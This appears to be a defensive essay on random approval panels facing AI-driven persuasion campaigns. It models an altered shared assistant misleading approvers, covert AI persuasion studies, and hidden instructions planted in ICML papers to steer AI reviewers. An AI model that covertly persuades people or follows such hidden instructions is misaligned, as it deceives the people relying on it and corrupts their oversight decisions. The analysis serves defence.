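Random selection protects least against friendship, because an AI companion could befriend 60 people at once, and few people would report a friendly assistant. It isn't clear how much this would achieve, since Kalla's hidden persuader barely changed its users' views in eight weeks.

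### Sixty witnesses or three

An attacker who approaches 60 people is more likely to be reported than one who approaches three. Suppose each person approached has a chance p of reporting the attempt, independently of the others, and that a report stops the request. Suppose also that the conversion rate is 0.6 and that people who will approve the request don't report anything. An attacker who knows the panel approaches only its three members and succeeds 21.6% of the time whatever p is, because success requires all three to approve and approvers don't report. An attacker who doesn't know the panel has to approach all 60 people, and needs the three panel members to approve and the other 57 people to stay silent.

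| Chance that each person reports | Someone reports, 60 approached | Someone reports, 3 approached | Request passes, panel drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 45% | 3% | 12.2% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.3% | 20.4% |

At these reporting rates, the attacker gains nothing by approaching fewer people, because that lowers its chance of reaching all three panel members. At a 5% reporting rate, random selection cuts the risk from 21.6% to 1.2%, even though the attacker can reach the whole pool. At 0.1%, it hardly changes the risk.

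The best evidence on whether people notice hidden persuasion is a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, having randomly marked one book in five as sponsored without telling most participants. Among people using a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, and 40.7% with a chatbot also told to hide its intent.

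Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the promoting chatbot and 14.6% of those who used the one that hid its intent said yes. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

If 14.6% of approvers noticed a hidden campaign and all of them reported it, a campaign against 60 people would almost never stay secret. But the shoppers were answering a direct question soon after the conversation. An approver has to become suspicious without a prompt, decide it is worth mentioning, and know whom to tell. If only one in 30 of those who notice does all this, p is about 0.5%, and somebody reports about a quarter of campaigns against the whole pool.

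An organisation can estimate p in its test exercises by counting how many approvers report a misleading assistant before anyone asks them about it. It can then ask the rest to say in their own words what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve, a question used in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of a manipulative AI adviser. Their answers would show how many had suspicions but didn't report them.

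AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. This is only mildly reassuring if most targets wouldn't notice, because campaigns could then be common but rarely reported.

The risk of being reported also limits how hard an attacker can push. In the shopping experiment, 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, and the chatbot that hid its intent raised that share by only about half as much as the one that didn't. If approvers responded like the shoppers, all three members of a panel would approve 22.9% of the time under the stronger persuasion and 6.7% under the hidden kind. An attacker who knows who is on the panel can push harder because only three people might report it. Random selection makes the attacker contend with 60 people, which may weaken the persuasion even if nobody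 makes a report.

But witnesses can fail together, just as approvers can. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of reporting a clumsy campaign and no chance of reporting a skilful one, and that half of all campaigns are clumsy. The average chance is still 5%, but only about half of the campaigns against 60 people get reported, instead of 95%. The unreported campaigns are the skilful ones, which are probably also the most convincing.

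Random selection also adds no witnesses if the attacker changes the assistant so that it misleads people only when they ask about the harmful request. The attacker then faces three witnesses whether or not the panel is random.

If one approver reports an attempt, the organisation can protect the rest of the pool by warning them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned some of their American participants before an AI tried to change their views. Across two studies with about 3,200 people, the warnings cut the persuasive effect by about 46%. If warnings cut the 21-point effect of one openly persuasive conversation by the same proportion, the conversion rate would fall from 26% to about 16%, and the chance that all three approve would fall from 1.8% to 0.4%.

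Warnings helped the shoppers much less. When Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly different from the 61.2% who did so without the warning or labels. The shoppers may have had no strong preference for a warning to protect, whereas people with settled political views did. An approver judging an unfamiliar request is probably more like the shoppers, so the organisation should stop the suspect request rather than rely on a warning.

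Telling people about the persuasion after they have decided seems to do even less. When the shoppers learned which books the chatbot had pushed, the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about five percentage points. The original members of a panel may likewise stand by their decision, so an organisation that discovers a campaign after a vote should draw a new panel and give it corrected information.

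### Friends on the panel

Random selection also protects against people inside the scheme. Suppose six of the 60 approvers have agreed to pass each other's requests. A requester who could choose three of the six would always succeed, but a random draw of three approvers would come entirely from the six only 0.06% of the time.

This protection is weaker but still useful when an outside campaign reaches everyone else. If the campaign converts 30% of the other 54 approvers, the request passes 5% of the time, compared with 2.7% if there were no colluders. If the colluders could choose the panel themselves, the request would always pass.

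People have long used lotteries to prevent this kind of arrangement. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg draws on histories of the practice to argue that its main purpose was usually to keep any faction from taking over public institutions. Athens used lotteries to make it harder for powerful men to promote their followers. Italian republics used them to stop factions from manipulating elections, and England introduced them for juries so that the powerful could not interfere with trials.

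Bagg also cites the political theorist Peter Stone, who points out that any procedure that lets good reasons influence who is chosen can let bad ones do so too. A lottery excludes both, so an organisation that uses one can't choose the approver who knows most about payments servers. It should therefore let only people who can judge such a request into the pool.

### Bagg's citizen juries

Many supporters of lotteries want to replace elected legislators with a random sample of citizens. Bagg thinks this would fail because legislation covers so many connected subjects that the citizens would need years of training, and whoever trained and briefed them could manipulate them.

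Bagg would instead use randomly selected citizens for oversight. A citizen oversight jury would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a private interest over the public one. Advocates would argue each side, so the jurors would not depend on a supposedly neutral official for their information.

According to Bagg, a randomly selected jury resists three kinds of influence. Wealthy interests can't choose its members. The members have no official careers for a company to advance, whereas a regulator might be offered a well-paid job later. They also don't share the habits and blind spots of the people who usually hold office. That leaves bribes and threats, which Bagg considers much easier to police. Courts already protect jurors from them through anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial.

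An office panel gets only the first of these benefits. Its members have careers in the organisation, and often the same managers and training.

Bagg assumes that influence works through a decision-maker's selection, career or social circle, or through crude pressure after selection. An AI system that talks to the whole population before the draw needs none of these. A media blackout that begins when jurors are chosen doesn't change what they already believe. Bagg counts it as an advantage that ordinary people hold their political views less tightly than elites do, and so are more willing to change them when they learn something new. But that openness would also help an attacker spreading false information.

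The narrow question and the opposing advocates give better protection against early influence. An attacker who doesn't know which merger will come before a jury can't sway the public on it in advance. Even if the attacker guesses correctly, an opposing advocate can rebut the attacker's false claims, provided the advocate knows what jurors have heard.

### Election by jury

Supporters of election by jury offer random selection as a safeguard against AI persuasion. They argue that AI makes it cheap to produce convincing disinformation and aim it at individual voters, who rarely have time to check what they hear. They propose that a random group of citizens elect officials on everyone's behalf. The jurors would be paid, required to serve, and protected from outside influence. They would spend one to three weeks hearing and questioning the candidates, then score them in a secret ballot.

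The proposal rests on two claims. The first is that a random sample has the same interests as the population, so no group can use it for its own purposes. The second is that ordinary people can judge competently when they have protected time and hear competing arguments. Supporters cite randomly chosen grand juries in the American state of Georgia, which already appoint members of ethics boards, election boards and water authorities, as evidence that this can work.

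Supporters also use the witness calculation. If each approach to a juror has a 5% chance of leading to a report, someone who tries to bribe 14 jurors is more likely than not to be reported, and with 30 jurors the chance is 79%. They suggest a jury the size of the cube root of the electorate, which gives 20 jurors for a town of 8,000 voters and about 620 for the United States.

These figures are for bribes and threats against jurors after the draw. Persuading the public beforehand is usually legal, and most people wouldn't know whom to report it to.

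Drawing a representative jury doesn't help here either, because the jury reflects the population's views after the attacker has changed them. Suppose a campaign raises support for a candidate from 45% to 55% before the jury is drawn. The chance that a random jury of 620 people contains a majority for that candidate rises from less than 1% to more than 99%.

So the safeguard depends on whether the hearings undo the earlier influence. They might, because much of the effect of persuasion fades within weeks and rival candidates have a strong motive to correct false claims that hurt them. Supporters cite a series of public debates in which, on average, 32% of the audience changed sides after hearing both. Those results show that people can change their minds quickly when they hear opposing arguments, but not that they moved towards the truth. The hearings would also leave a false belief in place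 if no candidate had a reason to challenge it.

An approval panel may have only an afternoon to decide, and nobody has to argue against the request unless the organisation appoints someone to do so. That person would also need to know what the approvers have read and heard over the past few months.

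## Keeping part of the pool out of reach

Suppose an attacker has reached 48 of the 60 approvers. Just over half of the possible three-person panels then consist entirely of reached approvers. If each of the 48 would approve the harmful request nine times in ten (s = 0.9), and each of the other 12 one time in twenty (b = 0.05), all three members of a randomly drawn panel approve 38% of the time. If the attacker has reached the same share of a pool of 600, the figure is 39%.

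If the organisation always gives one seat to one of the 12 unreached people and draws the other two from the 48, the chance that all three approve is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4%. The table compares this with other changes, all under the rule that every member must approve.

| Change | Harmful request passes |
|---|---|
| None: three drawn from all 60 | 38% |
| Pool enlarged to 600, with 480 reached | 39% |
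| Same panel, drawn later | 38% |
| A fourth member, also drawn from all 60 | 28% |
| One seat reserved for the 12 | 4% |
| Two seats reserved for the 12 | 0.2% |
| All three seats reserved for the 12 | 0.01% |

A plain random panel would need ten members to do as well as a panel of three with one reserved seat. In this example, 12 people the attacker can't reach add more protection than 540 new approvers who read the same newsletter and use the same assistant as everybody else.

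The 4% risk barely changes if the exposed approvers are misled together. If the two always decided alike, the risk would be 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. It can't exceed 5%, because the request also needs approval from the reserved member, who approves only 5% of the time.

The holder of the reserved seat needs a veto, though. Under a majority rule, the two exposed members can outvote the third, and the request passes about 82% of the time with or without a reserved seat. Reserving two of the three seats would lower that to about 9%.

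### What a reserve member does differently

The 12 people in this example escaped the attacker's influence by chance. An organisation can't rely on that, and may not know who they are. An isolated reserve is a group of eligible approvers whom the organisation deliberately keeps off the shared channels. The inventory of channels shows which ones matter most, and the employer's assistant will often be the most important.

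Members of the reserve have to do more work than other approvers. If the organisation handles ten requests a week and reserves one seat on each, each of the reserve's 12 members serves on five requests every six weeks, twice as many as anyone else. If reading the documents and checking the facts takes three hours a request, the reserve takes 30 hours of staff time a week.

If reserve members don't use a shared assistant for approval work, an altered assistant can't mislead them just before the vote. However, they will work more slowly and may miss a problem that a good assistant would have pointed out. If that raised their base rate from 5% to 10%, the panel's risk would double to 8%.

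A rule against using the assistant won't be enough to keep part of the pool out of reach. Some papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The following year, ICML divided its reviewers into two groups. One could use AI to understand papers and polish reviews, and the other had agreed not to use it at all. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI was put in the second group. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference still caught 506 reviewers in that group using AI, in 795 reviews. That is about 1% of all the conference's reviews, so the share of the second group's reviews must have been higher.

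The organisers caught them by hiding an instruction in every submitted paper for any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to evade and may catch only the most careless cases, so the true number was probably higher.

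If a reserve member secretly uses the altered assistant on one request in ten, the panel's risk rises from 4% to 11%. If they use it on half of all requests, it returns to 38%. An organisation could check for this by hiding similar text in the reserve's documents, but it would be safer to give reserve members the request on paper, or on a computer that can't open the assistant.

Approvers who read the original document instead of a model's summary won't follow hidden instructions, because they can't see them, though they can still fall for false claims in the visible text. In ICML's own trials, most leading models followed hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, so a requester who hides instructions in a document has a good chance of slanting its summary.

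Reading the originals takes time, and the attacker may have influenced them. A requester may have drafted the form with the same altered assistant, or the attacker may have replaced a file in the shared folder. The reserve should therefore get records that existed before the request, such as the signed contract or the payments server's settings, directly from whoever keeps them.

Reserve members should check facts with a source the requester can't alter. For example, if a request says that a supplier passed a security audit, a reserve member should phone the auditor using a number from the organisation's records, because a dishonest requester can put an accomplice's number on the form. This check delays the decision, and some facts have no outside source.

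Checking the claims in a request isn't enough either. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information, belief still rose by about 4.6 points out of 100, apparently because the AI chose suggestive facts and left out the context. A reserve member should therefore check at least one thing the request doesn't mention, such as which functions of the payments server will be off during maintenance.

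Some members will need an assistant, for example to search thousands of pages. Giving them a model from a different supplier protects them from tampering with the shared assistant, but the same false document may still mislead both models.

Suppose a false audit report has fooled the shared assistant, and the reserve member uses a different one. The member approves half the time if the report fools that assistant too, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel approves is then 4% if the report never fools the second assistant, 22% if it does so half the time, and 40.5% if it always does. A second assistant also requires a contract, a security review and some training.

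The supplier's name is a poor predictor of whether two assistants will fail together. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. Spiro suggests that models from rival companies make similar errors because they learn from much of the same internet text, get similar training from human feedback, and share a basic design.

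Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, examined which models fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, since texts that share patterns compress well together. They adjusted for patterns that come only from how often each character appears. On ten separate sets of test questions, the pairs whose writing was least alike had about half the excess of shared wrong answers of the most similar pairs. Similarity in meaning between the answers made almost no difference to that excess.

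Even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, and the relationship was modest. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also shows that estimates of how alike models are depend on the baseline, models and questions used. An organisation choosing a second assistant should therefore test both assistants on its own kind of request, with a doctored document in the file, and count how often the same document fools both.

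### When the attacker goes after the reserve

An attacker who learns that every panel includes one of 12 particular people will concentrate on those 12. If the same person always held the reserved seat, the attacker would need to win over only that person. If a direct approach to someone in the reserved group also works nine times in ten, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, the same as if the organisation had drawn all three members from the exposed group.

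Random selection becomes useful again when the shared channels don't reach part of the pool. The attacker has to approach the members of this reserve individually, and can approach only a limited number before the draw.

| Reserve | Members the attacker has approached | Harmful request passes |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1 | 73% |
| 12 people, one drawn | 3 | 21% |
| 24 people, one drawn | 3 | 13% |
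| 12 people, one drawn | 12 | 73% |

Unlike adding people to the exposed pool, adding them to the reserve lowers the risk, provided the organisation can isolate 24 people as well as it can 12. An attacker who approaches the whole reserve also risks being reported. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 will.

The timing condition for the whole panel also applies to the reserved seat, so the organisation should draw that seat's holder last and allow them no contact with outsiders before the vote.

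Keeping the reserve's names secret would help, but they are hard to hide. An attacker who controls the assistant can see from its usage log who never opens it. If reserve members use the assistant for other work to blend in, the attacker can reach them through it. It is better to have plenty of people outside the reserve who don't use the assistant either, so that not using it doesn't identify reserve members.

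False claims can also reach the reserve through colleagues. A reserve member who has lunch with the other 48 approvers will hear that the supplier passed its audit, and may not know that the claim came from the assistant. New members may also bring in false beliefs they picked up on the shared channels. Rotating members frequently would make the reserve harder to target, but it would make these beliefs more difficult to keep out.

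People who rarely use AI may be easier to persuade if the attacker does reach the reserve. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. These correlations don't show that using AI makes anyone more resistant. Still, a sceptic who knows the tools well looks like a better choice for the reserve than someone who has avoided them.

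### Correcting approvers who have been misled

An organisation that discovers an attacker has influenced its approvers may be able to undo some of the damage. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants who had talked to the misleading AI then learned that it might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of an AI model rebutted its false claims one by one.

In the first experiment, the misleading conversation raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and the correction lowered it by 19.2, leaving people less convinced of the theory than they were at the start. In the second experiment, which used a model with its normal safeguards, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. In the last experiment, the researchers also gave the correcting conversation to people whom an AI had already talked out of a conspiracy theory, and the effect of the earlier conversation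 persisted. A correction sent by mistake may therefore do little harm to people whose beliefs are already accurate.

These were very good conditions for a correction. It came immediately, and the correcting model had the full transcript of the misleading conversation and the persuader's instructions. An organisation that wants to copy this has to log what its assistant tells approvers and every change to the assistant's instructions, and store the logs where an attacker can't edit them. The theories the participants chose were also nearly all false, and anyone could check them online, whereas the truth about a payments request may exist only in the organisation's own records.

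The correction can be a single written message. *Just the Facts* found that one AI-written message tailored to the person's stated beliefs reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as a dialogue did. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI not to use facts and arguments. An organisation could therefore ask each approver what they believe about the request and send a written reply that addresses those beliefs. The reply has to go through a channel the attacker doesn't control, because a fake correction could mislead the whole pool again.

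A general warning is weaker than a specific correction. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, involving 2,582 people, in which warnings about a slanted writing assistant did not reduce its influence, whether people saw them before or after using it.

In another experiment, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warning people that the chatbot's training favoured the political party they opposed did work. Approvers rarely have a party loyalty to appeal to, so a correction should say which claim was false and give the evidence.

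The accuracy instruction could help prevent the damage. In the conspiracy experiments, it cut the misleading AI's effect by roughly two thirds, partly because the AI refused or argued the other way in about 15% of conversations. If a similar instruction cut the effect on approvers by two thirds, s would fall from 0.9 to about 0.33, and the plain panel's risk would drop from 38% to about 2%. This would help more than the reserved seat does, but only if the attacker leaves the instruction in place. It is therefore most useful when the organisation writes the instructions for the AI system asking for permission.

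### What sixty clean tests prove

Test requests can check whole panels as well as individual approvers. If an organisation plants 60 harmful test requests among its real ones and the panels refuse them all, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be above zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives a simple formula for how high it could be.

If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no wrong approvals in n independent tests is (1 − π)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to a chosen small number α:

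upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

With n = 60 and α = 0.05, the limit is 4.9%, so the organisation can say with 95% confidence that its panels approve fewer than about 5% of requests like the ones it planted. To get the limit below 1%, it would need 299 clean tests. Carter and Woolson, writing about side effects in medical trials, warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm.

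The formula also applies to individuals. It would take 59 clean tests to support the 5% base rate assumed for the reserve, or about five for each of the 12 members.

The limit covers only requests like the planted ones under the conditions of the test, and a future campaign will differ. The organisation wrote the planted requests, while an attacker will choose whichever request its preparation has made most convincing. Unless the organisation ran a campaign of its own, nobody was working on the approvers during the test. The 60 tests may also contain much less information than 60 independent ones. If they used only six stories, and each story fooled either every approver or none, the organisation has in effect run six tests, and the limit is 39%.

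People may also recognise a test and take more care. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so announced tests may overstate the analysts' accuracy.

### Fields that plant test items

The Houston Forensic Science Center has put fake cases into its laboratory's ordinary work since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that analysts had completed 901 of them by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as fakes. The clues included submission forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

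In another 40 cases, analysts knew they were taking part in a special check. Excluding these and the 51 leaves 810 clean tests and gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. But the laboratory's standard for "satisfactory" was sometimes generous. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory responded by adding a third check. An approval panel can also fail this way if two people miss the same line of a form.

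Houston aims for fake cases to make up 5% of its casework, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a fake and pay $1 if they mistake a real case for a fake. At Houston's rate, an organisation with 500 approval requests a year would plant 25 fakes a year and need more than two years to reach 60.

Airport screening shows how planted tests can give false comfort. GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office, found in *Aviation Security* (2019) that screeners caught fewer weapons and explosives at checkpoints when visiting teams ran the tests than when airports' own staff ran the same tests. At one airport, staff reused the same test bag, and screeners often recognized it. At another, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during the tests. When government inspectors tested several checkpoints at one airport,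 they did so simultaneously because word of a test spreads.

GAO also found that the tests didn't match the threats. The screening agency's 2016 risk assessment described 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 test scenarios for the following year used those lanes. An approval scheme has the same flaw if all its planted requests are crude forgeries and none comes with a false summary from the shared assistant.

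Outside testers have found serious weaknesses at American checkpoints, which failed about 80% of undercover tests in 2017 and 95% in 2015 (Fortune, 2017). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a later classified audit using undercover testers again raised serious concerns. The organisation also has to act on what it finds. GAO reported that the agency's inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing them, but that none had been formally resolved by September 2018.

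Planting test items can improve people's performance as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as harmful requests usually are. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search screens for a letter T that appeared only 10% of the time. Adding screens that always contained a T, and showing people where it was, helped them find more of the real ones. When there were two possible targets, people improved mainly at finding the one the researchers had planted more often. Many airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. However, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of the images look unrealistic.

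*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 people in 17 campaigns. People who clicked on one had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. An organisation could similarly use its planted requests to choose reserve members, leaving out anyone who has approved one.

An organization should not expect training to fix the people who fall for phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten fake phishing campaigns on more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months and concluded in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that the usual training had limited value. Employees who had recently taken the annual course were no less likely to fall for the emails, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

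### Choosing between a larger pool, a later draw and a reserved seat

An organisation can decide among the three changes in this order:

1. Decide how much risk the action can tolerate, then calculate the current risk with low, middle and high estimates of reach. If the high estimate gives an acceptable answer, leave the scheme alone.
2. Ask whether new approvers would be out of the attacker's reach. If the attacker has to bribe or persuade people one at a time, they mostly would be, and enlarging the pool is the cheapest fix. If they would use the same newsletter and assistant as everyone else, don't bother.
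3. Ask whether the attacker needs to know who is on the panel. If so, and there is time to win the members over between the draw and the vote, draw later and cut off contact until they have voted. A later draw won't help if the influence was already in place.
4. If reach is still high, reserve a seat with a veto, and fill it by a late random draw from at least a dozen isolated people. Recalculate the risk on the assumption that the person drawn breaks isolation one time in ten. In the example of 48 approvers reached out of 60, this gives 11%, against 38% for the plain panel.
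5. If that is still too high, reserve a second seat, which brings the example down to about 1.6% with the same leak. If the organisation can't keep even a dozen people isolated, it should limit what a single approval can do, for instance by capping the payment or making the change easy to reverse.
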